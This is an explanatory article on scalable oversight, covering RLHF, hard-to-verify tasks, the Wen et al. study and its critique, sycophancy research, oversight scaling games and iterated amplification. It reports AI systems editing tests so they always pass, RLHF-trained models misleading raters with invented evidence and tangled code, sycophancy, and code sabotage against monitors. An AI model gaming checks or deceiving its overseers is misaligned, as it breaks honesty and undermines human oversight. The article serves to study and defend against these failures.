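# Scalable oversight and question-asking: supervising AI work that people cannot easily check

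## What scalable oversight is and where questions come into it

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. It arises during training, when human judgements shape what a system learns to do, and during use, when somebody has to decide whether to trust an answer, accept a piece of code or let an AI agent (a system that carries out actions by itself) go ahead. The person or model that does the judging is called the overseer. The difference in ability between the system and its overseer is called the capability gap, and the problem gets harder as the gap widens.

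Questions are useful in scalable oversight because an overseer who cannot judge a piece of work directly can often still learn something by asking about it. For example, a patient who doesn't know enough to choose a drug can ask the doctor why they prescribed this one instead of a cheaper one. Whether the answer helps depends on how much of it the patient can check and whether the doctor has any reason to mislead. Research on scalable oversight studies the same situation when an AI answers the questions, and sometimes when an AI asks them too.

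### Two statements of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight among five practical problems that could lead machine learning systems to do unintended harm. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers want the robot to maximise something like how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can do well on these signals without cleaning the office properly, for example by sweeping the mess under a rug. The robot should also throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could check whether it is doing this correctly by asking people if they have lost anything,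 but it can ask only occasionally.

The remedy they develop furthest is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. In their variant, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts, though its designers still score it on all of them. They are most interested in a version where the agent chooses when to request its reward but must make few requests. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a detailed human evaluation quite well, that a scan for visible dirt takes even less effort, and when each substitute stops working. Research on scalable oversight therefore included AIs that could ask only a few questions from early on.

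In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, define the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". They want labels, rewards and critiques that stay reliable after models pass roughly human level, including when a model has information its overseers lack or deliberately misleads them. No system that broadly capable existed in 2022, so they studied non-experts supervising a model on questions beyond the non-experts' own knowledge, a design known as sandwiching.

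These statements differ in how much extra time would help. The office user in the 2016 statement can judge the work but is busy, and she would get it right if she had the afternoon. Bowman and colleagues' overseer may have the afternoon and still be unable to judge the work. Scarce attention has to be rationed, through quick proxies, samples and well-timed requests. If the person lacks the ability, methods that only save time don't help, and the work has to be turned into a form the person can judge.

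Later writers often conflate the two. *The Oversight Game* (2025) attributes the ability version to the 2016 paper, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites both papers for the supervision of systems more intelligent than humans. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes them more carefully, listing the cost of frequent human evaluation separately from the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

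Theorists study a mathematical version of the problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a function f that encodes people's true preferences by assigning the right output to each input. This function is hard for people to compute but easy for the AI. Some answers come with a certificate that people can check. For example, if the AI claims that some choice of true and false values makes a long logical formula true, it can provide the values, and a person only has to plug them in. The paper criticizes earlier theory for assuming that the AI computes f and for offering little explanation of how training would get a model to learn it.

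### How human judgement enters training

The training method that makes the problem pressing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline it has four steps.

1. A model produces two or more answers to the same request.
2. A human rater reads them and marks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices, until it gives each answer a score that predicts which one a rater would prefer.
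4. Developers then use reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers with high scores. The reward model stands in for the rater on the great mass of answers that no person reads.

In the usual formulation the scores r(A) and r(B) fix the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The formula has no term for whether A is correct, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that raters notice and reward it. If raters regularly prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the fluent answer scores higher and training produces more like it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had sketched a forerunner of the reward model, called "supervised reward learning", as a way to apply a few detailed human evaluations to many attempts. Any mistakes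 in those evaluations are applied to the many attempts too.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe this dependence on human evaluation as a fundamental limit of RLHF. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, explains it with a graph. In the graph, the difficulty of the tasks that AI can attempt rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where these two lines cross.

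Some training does not use human raters. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in AI to tasks whose results a program can check, such as numerical answers, formal proofs and code with tests. Even this checking can fail, because AI systems in slightly misconfigured environments often edit the tests so that they always pass. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* offers the rule of thumb that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. If that is right, the tasks left for human judgement will increasingly be those that are hard to judge.

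### Four reasons an output is hard to check

Tasks can be hard to check in several different ways. Nardo (2026), in *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing all birds into ravens and non-ravens. Grouping hard-to-check tasks into four broader kinds is enough to see which questions could help.

An overseer may lack the expertise to check an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can read the whole reply and still not know if it is true. Bowman and colleagues also use medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with much debunked research and amateur opinion. They ask whether a group of non-clinicians could get only sound advice from it without consulting a doctor or the literature. The group could ask the same question in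 many ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee sound advice. A model that has learned a popular error may well repeat it consistently.

People may also be unable to check AI work because there is too much of it, even if they could understand any one part. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an extreme case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and some 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR's small team had AI systems do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and then had to wonder whether those systems were reporting truthfully on the agents.

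Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI work will exceed what people can oversee well before the work itself passes expert understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. An engineer who could understand any one change may approve hundreds without understanding them. If they are right, the shortage of human attention described in the 2016 statement is the more urgent half of the problem in AI laboratories, however the capability gap changes.

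Sometimes the overseer lacks information. A manager who approves a taxi receipt was not in the taxi, so she cannot verify the trip herself, however skilled she is at accounting. With AI, the system under review may also control what the overseer sees. Even skilled reviewers struggle when they lack context. OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to grade an AI code reviewer's comments. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that the engineers found it very hard to tell correct comments from mistaken ones when they had not written the code and did not maintain it. More than once, Trębacz thought a comment on her own old code was wrong until an hour of digging showed that it was right.

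There may also be no agreed standard of correctness. Two sisters editing a eulogy for their father can be intelligent, unhurried and fully informed, and still disagree about whether to keep the joke. Leike wondered whether anyone has a good system for working out what good economic policy is. In such cases, asking questions can reveal what each person values, but not a right answer they all already accept.

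Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. Money and machines can help a lot with volume, and a reader who replied to Nardo's post expected AI to take over much sooner on tasks that are merely expensive to verify than on the rest. The overseer can sometimes get missing information by asking for it. Expertise takes longer to acquire, and disagreement about standards may never go away. A real task often presents several of these obstacles at once. For example, a code change may be long, involve an unfamiliar library, and serve a purpose that nobody wrote down.

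### What a proof checker changes

Proof checkers, which are programs that test formal proofs, give mathematics an unusually good way around the first two obstacles. The best known at present is Lean. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its definitions in a formal language, then writes the proof as a chain of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program tests every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. It works equally well whether or not the author is honest, and the person who runs it doesn't need to follow the argument.

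On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The theorem is that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop infinite speeds in finite time under a smooth outside force. The written proof is 166 pages long, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it in 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check, done in Lean, gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can rerun the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

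*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates how much human labour the formalisation would have taken. An old rule of thumb allowed forty hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. If a research page takes twenty times the effort, 166 pages come to 132,800 person-hours. Few people would have paid for a check of that size before, and a computer system can now do it in less than a day. The ratio between the two times is only rough, because the factor of twenty is a guess and human working hours are a different measure from elapsed time, but the change is still large.

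Lean cannot confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose somebody means to formalise the claim that a smooth solution exists for all time, but mistakenly writes that one exists up to some time T. Mathematicians have long known the weaker claim. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might take it for a solution to a famous problem. The OpenAI result also needed careful reading. It establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem, which allow an outside force, so it does not show that fluids blow up unaided. The Next Web noted that the published text narrowed the claim in ways that the announcement had not.

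People therefore need to read only the statement and its definitions instead of the whole proof. This is a real gain, but the reading takes an expert, and most of what people ask of AI, such as tidying an office, has no formal statement in a language like Lean.

### Clarifying questions, probing questions, and who asks them

A clarifying question, such as "Is this the theorem we meant?", addresses an unclear goal. An AI asks it to find out what a person wants or permits. A probing question, such as "Does this step follow?", tests whether a claim, an argument or a piece of work holds up. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly distinguishes tasks that are fuzzy because the goal is unclear from tasks that are fuzzy because it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached a clear goal.

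Answers from users and answers from models should be treated differently. When an agent asks its user whether to keep the old files, her reply largely settles the matter because she is the authority on what she wants, though she may answer hastily or change her mind when she sees the result. If an overseer asks a model whether it tested its code on empty input, the reply is only evidence, because the model may be mistaken or may have learned that "yes" earns a better score. A probing question is of little use unless the overseer can check something in the answer or compare it with something else.

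In the most familiar arrangement, the overseer questions the AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that in everyday use the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers call this consultancy when the model argues for an answer, possibly a wrong one, and a weaker judge questions it. In debate, a second AI argues for the opposing answer. Direct questions cannot settle everything an overseer would like to know. One example from Steinhardt's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) is whether the model has an objective that it would not admit to if asked. Steinhardt proposes training a separate assistant on a large body of experiments on the model. The overseer would ask the assistant, which would turn the question into a criterion that experiments can test and then produce the data.

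An AI can also question the person it works for, as the cleaning robot does when it asks whether anybody has lost a phone. If it asks too few questions, it throws away the phone. But each question interrupts people, who stop listening or stop using the robot if it asks too many. *The Oversight Game* treats the choice of whether to ask as strategic, with both the AI and the human deciding when oversight is worthwhile.

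Finally, an AI can ask a reviewer to look again. It might point to one line of a program and suggest an input on which that line fails. Leike argued that this helps because confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. Each prompt still takes some of the reviewer's time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the written account by the OpenAI team behind the code reviewer, includes that time in its test for whether a comment is worth posting. The harm the comment would prevent, weighted by the chance that it is correct, must exceed the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. The team accepted that the tool would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they expected developers to bypass a noisy tool.

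Either a person or a model can ask questions that clarify or questions that check. A person may ask a model how it understood the request, which clarifies. A model that asks "are you sure this figure is in dollars?" may be both clarifying the request and checking the figure.

### Where practice stands

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that the field had made progress in limited scenarios but that there was "no documented case" of frontier AI laboratories using such scalable oversight protocols in production. This seems right if "protocols" means debate and similar structured methods, but not if it includes scalable oversight in Leike's broad sense, AI that helps people evaluate AI. Ten months earlier Trębacz and colleagues had reported that an AI reviewer checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and that programmers alter their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.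 Trębacz's talk presents this as scalable oversight in practice, though it involves no judge who questions an adviser and no opposing debaters. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, and the team names over-reliance on a clean review as a serious risk.

Nothing from the following month overturns it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, still treats how a model would learn the right function at all as an open question. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safety methods for AI agents, describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and considers it premature to rank the main oversight methods for agents in production. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better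 than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research or engineering and question the staff responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The staff answer without AI help. They must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and that they know the main findings well. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the industry as a whole understands. The knowledge can be spread across a team, as long as someone responsible understands each key aspect. If the team fails, work on that contribution stops, as does any release that depends on it, until the team corrects the failure. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

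Their evidence that such audits are needed comes partly from leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose while human review comments per line fell. This is an imperfect measure, since a reviewer may read closely and have nothing to add. A definition that Anthropic uses is perhaps more telling. The company reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, which means that Claude completes most of a task while a human supervises and approves the result. The definition does not require the human to understand the result. An audit would expose a lack of understanding, but it would not show that the work is sound, because a team can explain a flawed experiment fluently and in good faith. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose the audits as an addition to checks on the work itself.

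## What happens when raters cannot check the answer

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right still has to rate it. The rating then depends on what the rater can see, such as whether the answer is fluent and confident, cites evidence, or agrees with the rater's own opinion. RLHF trains the model to earn high ratings.

### Why training favours the convincing answer

Suppose a model answers questions about tax rules, and a rater marks each answer right or wrong. The model can write plain answers, which only state a rule, or polished answers, which add a confident explanation and some references. Suppose also that the polished answers are wrong more often, but their mistakes are harder for the rater to spot.

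| | Plain answers | Polished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is correct | 70% | 60% |
| Rater approves a correct answer | 80% | 90% |
| Rater approves a wrong answer | 30% | 70% |
| Overall approval | 65% | 82% |

The last row follows from the others. If a is the share of correct answers, t the chance that the rater approves a correct one, and f the chance that the rater approves a wrong one, then

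approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

For the polished answers this gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. Training therefore moves the model towards the polished style. Its ratings rise by 17 points while its accuracy falls by 10, so a developer who watches only the ratings will think the model is improving. About one in seven of the approved plain answers is wrong, compared with about one in three of the approved polished answers.

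The result reverses if the rater can look up the rules. A rater who approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, in either style, would approve 68% of the plain answers and 59% of the polished ones. The same training method would then push the model towards the plain style, which is more accurate.

The formula also shows that each additional percentage point of accuracy raises approval by t − f points, which is half a point for the plain answers and a fifth of a point for the polished ones. Making the rater one percentage point more likely to accept wrong polished answers raises approval by two fifths of a point. Once the model has adopted the polished style, a one-point gain in persuasion therefore raises approval twice as much as a one-point gain in accuracy, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone.

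### An early test with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real raters, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

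The team trained small models on signals that imitate human approval. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model, built from user votes comparing chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one, built from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This crude signal matched a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's did.

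People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, it hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but the raters' verdicts changed a lot.

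| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, the f of the tax example. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Their effort had not dropped. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the training, and after it they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

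Training had changed the answers themselves. On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong choice. Their faulty programs were more tangled, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. One rater approved a program that passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's attempt at the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the rater wrote.

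As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the reading half of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The code also cut the passage so short for the model in training that in roughly 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain the answer. Under these conditions the model can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding plausible.

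Chandna and colleagues reran the set-up that uses the general reward model, this time with a newer model that reasoned in writing before answering. They also gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the gain depended on the full passages. However, the reward in that run did not rise at the expense of accuracy, which suggests that the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompting.

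In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team argues that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates real supervision, because people with limited time cannot check a long source for every answer. They have a point, since a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed and their raters had three. But even a hurried rater can look up one suspicious quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The original paper also presented its training as standard practice and did not mention that the passage was missing.

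The programming result looks more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human study for either task, so how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters remains unmeasured. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that commercial systems trained on user feedback have already shown this behaviour. The experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when the training signal doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

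### What later work has found

Much of the later evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Raters who hold a mistaken view tend to like answers that repeat it, so agreeing with them is an easy way to be convincing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

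It is harder to say how much of this preference a model absorbs. Researchers often measure sycophancy by counting how often a model changes its answer when the user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that this count mixes how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. A nearly undecided model will switch after a slight push. Across 13 model versions from before and after the later stages of training, those stages changed how firmly models held their answers far more than how far the user's claim moved them. Some of the sycophancy that earlier studies blamed on RLHF may therefore have been weaker confidence in the original answer.

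*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the mechanism mathematically and derives a fix. The fix is a constraint that stops agreement with users from rising during training, and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what unconstrained training would have produced. A constraint like this works for a bias that developers have already identified, so it doesn't protect against an invented statistic that nobody has noticed.

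*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because asking "which response is better?" loses too much of what the rater values. The paper is right that more data won't help by itself, since raters who can't see a mistake will keep rewarding it. But this doesn't show that comparisons can never work. The rater in the tax example needed only a way to look up the rules.

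Replacing the human rater with an AI doesn't necessarily help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two models revised texts with known flaws, both with and without a user's feedback. The revisions made without feedback fixed fewer of the flaws, but an AI judge consistently preferred them when the larger model had written them. On material from real users, it preferred them for the smaller model too. Training on that judge's verdicts would reward the model for leaving flaws in place.

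### Measuring the capability gap

These experiments hold the raters' ability fixed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates what happens as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. It treats supervision as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. Up to 14 language models played four such games, each taking both roles against the others: spotting a hidden opponent, judging a debate, finding sabotage in code and containing an AI in a simulated story.

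From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. If the gap is the adversary's rating minus the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The overseer's chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and 24% at a gap of 200. At a gap of 400 the exponent is 1, so the chance is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 it is about 1%.

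These ratings are for one game, and a model that is 400 points ahead in general ability isn't necessarily 400 points ahead in that game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. They assumed that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some threshold, a model can't play at all and extra ability makes no difference. Above it, skill rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows. Skill then stops rising, as it does in noughts and crosses once a player has learned never to lose.

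The overseer's chances depend on which role is easier at equal ability and which role gains more as ability grows. Suppose one point of general ability is worth one point in the game in either role. If the roles are equally hard, an overseer facing an AI that is 400 points more able has the 9% chance above. If overseeing is easier by 300 points, the AI leads by only 100, and the overseer's chance rises to 36%. But if adversaries gain more from each extra point of ability than overseers do, a wide enough gap in ability will cancel any such advantage.

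Engels and colleagues also consider supervision in stages, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. With the 300-point advantage, each of two 200-point stages has a 64% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is 41%, which is better than the single leap. With no advantage, each stage has a 24% chance and the pair only 6%, which is worse than the single leap. Working in stages therefore helps only where overseeing is already the easier job.

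With the best number of stages for each game, the overseer's estimated chance of success at a general gap of 400 points is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the hidden opponent, 10.0% for the sabotaged code and 9.4% for the simulated story. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

### From games to real supervision

These percentages are projections well beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, short of 400. The projections come from extending the fitted lines, on the assumption that the lines never level off.

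That assumption looks doubtful in the code game. More capable models won more often as saboteurs because more of their sabotage worked. Their working sabotage was no harder to detect. That gain has to stop when every attempt works, so the true figure for code could be well above 10%. On the other hand, the sabotage in the game was simple and often obvious to people, whereas a real attack could be spread across many files.

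The measure of general ability, Chatbot Arena ratings, comes from people voting for the answers they prefer, so it may partly reflect how well a model pleases voters. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the odd results among their weaker models. If pleasing voters is a separate skill from doing the work, the same 400-point gap could mean different things for oversight depending on the models.

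Real overseers also have some advantages over the players in the games. Most models at work are not trying to defeat their supervisor, and a person can run the code, ask a colleague or postpone the decision. But the models in the games were only told to play an adversary, not trained against their overseer, whereas RLHF gives a model thousands of attempts at the same raters' weak spots. This is how the model in Wen's study learned to write programs that passed tests it had never seen.

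The games' general finding, that supervision usually gets harder as the gap grows, is more credible than any of the percentages. It also fits tests of current systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected. Supervision can still work when the gap is large. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), weaker overseers kept a stronger, hostile agent's violations close to a preset rate on software tasks, although the method requires feedback after each action on whether that action did harm.

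### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many researchers are more hopeful than the games suggest, because an overseer doesn't have to be able to do work to judge it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is an answer. If most of what people want from AI is like this, a weak overseer can supervise a much stronger system. In terms of the games, the overseer would have a large advantage.

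There is some evidence for this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have used feedback from a small, specialised verifier to improve a strong language model in some respect. The rerun of the reading experiment is also consistent with it. The general reward model had been trained on chatbot votes, not on reading questions, but its feedback brought accuracy to 72% once it was given the passage.

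The hope that checking will be easy is weakest where the overseer has to confirm that something is absent. Passing several tests doesn't prove that a program has no bugs, even though failing one proves that it has a bug. In Wen's study, the model learned to pass the raters' quick checks of its programs. The official tests were a much better check, but somebody had to write about 34 of them for each puzzle. People who claim that checking is easy often mean a quick check, which may not be reliable.

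On other tasks, checking an answer takes as much work as producing one. To know whether an argument about a story supports the right answer, a rater may have to read the story, and could then answer the question without the argument. Expert code reviewers can face the same problem. One OpenAI engineer needed an hour to confirm a comment on her own old code.

Sometimes experts can't agree on what a successful check would be. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had mental-health experts rate AI responses for safety. Their agreement on whether a response kept appropriate boundaries was 0.087, on a scale where 1 means that all the differences in scores come from the responses and 0 means that none do. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. This suggests that judging a reply to a person in distress is no easier than writing one. A reward model can be trained on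 the experts' average scores, but the average may not match any expert's judgement.

A task can also become harder to check during training. In the programming experiment, raters' error rate rose from 31% to 46% after training, even though the same raters judged the same kinds of puzzle. A developer who confirms at the start that raters can judge a task well may find that they no longer can once a model has trained on their approval. Evidence that a model supplies to make checking easier can also become less useful. A rater with three minutes can't read the whole passage but can search it for a quotation, which will catch an invented one. But the trained models in Wen's study also defended wrong answers with real lines from the passage, and a rater who looked those up would have found them quoted accurately.

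## Breaking a hard question into questions a person can answer

Someone who cannot judge a long piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge parts of it. Decomposition means splitting a hard question into smaller ones whose answers a person can check, and combining the answers. Managers and committees have long worked this way. In 2018, two groups of researchers proposed ways to train AI using decomposition.

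### A worked example

Suppose a city makes its buses free for a year, and consultants then write a 300-page report concluding that this cut car traffic in the centre by 10%. A councillor with no training in statistics has one afternoon to decide whether the report supports that conclusion. She asks several copies of an AI model questions, and each copy reads only the pages it needs.

- Does the report support its conclusion?
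  - Did traffic fall by 10%?
    - Do the counts in the appendix give that figure? *Yes, they fell from 50,000 cars a day to 45,000.*
    - Did the counters stay in the same places? *Yes, all twelve did.*
    - Does any other evidence show the fall? *A pollution estimate does, but the consultants calculated it from the same counts.*
  - Did free buses cause the fall?
    - What else changed that year? *A bridge into the centre closed for repairs.*
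    - What happened to traffic on roads without buses? *It fell by 7%.*
  - Does the appendix contain results that the main text leaves out?
    - *Yes, a survey in which most new passengers said they used to walk.*

The councillor combines the answers from the bottom up. Traffic did fall by 10%, although the only evidence is one set of counts, since the pollution estimate is based on the same counts. Traffic also fell by 7% where no buses run, so most of the fall probably had another cause, such as the bridge. The survey fits this explanation. She concludes that the report supports the claim that traffic fell, but not the claim that free buses cut it by 10%.

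She doesn't have to read 300 pages. She can look up the 7% figure, which her verdict depends on most, in a few minutes. She could also check a few answers at random, or have two AIs debate the verdict and inspect only the branch where they disagree. But she had to think of asking about roads without buses. Otherwise, she might have accepted the conclusion even if every answer she got was correct.

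### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this kind of questioning into iterated amplification, a training method that works in a cycle.

1. A person receives a hard question and thinks of a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the sub-question. The person asks a few more, then answers the original question.
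3. Developers train the model to go straight from the original question to the person's final answer.
4. The person starts again with the improved model. Its sub-answers are now better, so the two together can handle harder questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work. The model then learns to answer questions that the person can answer alone, then questions that split into those, and so on. Once it can answer "did free buses cause the fall?" in one step, the councillor can use that as a single sub-question when she compares reports from ten cities. The person working with several copies of the model should always do a little better than one copy alone, so the model has better answers to learn from.

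To save human time, developers also train a second model to predict which sub-questions the person would ask and how they would combine the answers. This model produces most of the training data. The method needs no outside measure of a good answer because the standard comes from how the person splits questions and combines answers, including value judgements such as how much a shorter bus journey is worth.

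Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a fixed rule shuffles up to 64 items, and the model must work out where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. A question about 40 shuffles splits into two questions about 20. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. A short program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments tested whether the training cycle works when somebody already knows how to split the questions. They left open whether people can split real ones.

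### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to evaluation. Developers first train an assistant on a task that people can judge unaided. The assistant then helps people judge a second model on a harder task, the second model helps them judge a third, and so on. At each stage, developers use people's judgements to train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

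Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to rate it takes too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier for a person to judge than a novel. In the bus example, the councillor's verdict would become a rating for a model that writes consultants' reports.

Iterated amplification, in the form that Christiano and colleagues tested, trains a model to reproduce a person's answer. Recursive reward modelling instead uses the person's judgement to score whatever the model produces. It therefore relies on checking work being easier than producing it at every stage, which isn't true of all tasks.

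The split also has to cover everything that matters. If the assistants check the novel's plot, grammar and characters but nobody checks whether the model copied it from another book, training may reward copying. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what the split omits. They left open whether an early assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes later.

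### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a verdict needs 20 sub-answers and that each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

With 100 sub-answers, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%. Some mistakes do no harm, since the councillor would reach the same verdict even if the city had moved one of the twelve counters. But a person who needs every answer to be right can't rely on a 98% success rate across many sub-answers.

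Asking the same question several times helps. If three copies answer each yes-or-no question and the majority wins, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The chance that all 20 majority answers are right is then about 98%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model chose a single move, and the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the answer that first leads by k votes is right with probability

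1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

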